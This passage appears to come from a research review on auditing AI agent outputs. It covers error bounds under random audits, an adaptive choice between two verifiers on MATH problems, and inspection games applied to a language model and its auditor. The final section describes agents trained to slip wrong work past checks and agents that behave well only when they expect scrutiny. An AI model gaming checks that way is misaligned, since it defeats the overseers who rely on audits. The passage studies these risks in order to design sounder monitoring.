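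They prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η is the size of each adjustment and γ is the chance of a random audit. With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 3 percentage points for 1,000 expected errors. This limit applies to the average over repeated use, so a single stream of decisions can miss the target by more.

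At an error rate of 5%, it takes 20,000 steps to reach 1,000 errors. The guarantee is not useful after one run, which has only 2.5 expected errors. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues suggest limiting uncaught errors as a share of all decisions instead. With the same settings, this share can exceed its target by at most 0.15 percentage points after 20,000 steps. Both guarantees assume that the auditor is always right.

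Hajihashemi and Shen's system also learns which of two lightweight verifiers to use. It chooses one at random for each response, gradually favoring the one that better combines low resource use with accurate scores.

In a stream of MATH problems that alternated between easy and hard blocks, the system had a 55% chance of choosing the cheaper verifier on easy problems and a 19% chance on hard ones. It solved 73.3% of the problems, compared with 67.8% and 69.8% when it used either verifier alone.

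Choosing between verifiers may not have caused the improvement. The choice depends on past results, so it can't adapt when the difficulty changes at every problem. Yet the system still solved 72.5% of problems under that condition, compared with 68.3% and 68.8% for the single verifiers, and had the lowest cost. Much of the advantage probably comes from comparing each answer with the generator's other answers, which the single verifiers didn't do.

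### When errors respond to checking

All of these models assume that the agent's error rate doesn't depend on the checking policy. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but not if training has rewarded an agent for getting wrong work past a check. Inspection games model an inspector and someone who may break the rules if they expect to gain from it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport as an example. If inspectors check nobody, passengers have no reason to pay, and if they check everyone, they collect no fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who don't pay is the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. At this break-even rate, checking a passenger costs as much as it brings in on average. In the running example, the break-even error rate with a perfect check would be 1.1%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*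 (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar game to a language model and its auditor. In its equilibrium, penalizing the language model more heavily makes the auditor check less often and leaves the error rate unchanged. Checks also become less effective when they are predictable. Fines covered only about half the cost of Munich's inspectors, partly because regular fare dodgers recognized them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those that a warning triggers, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.
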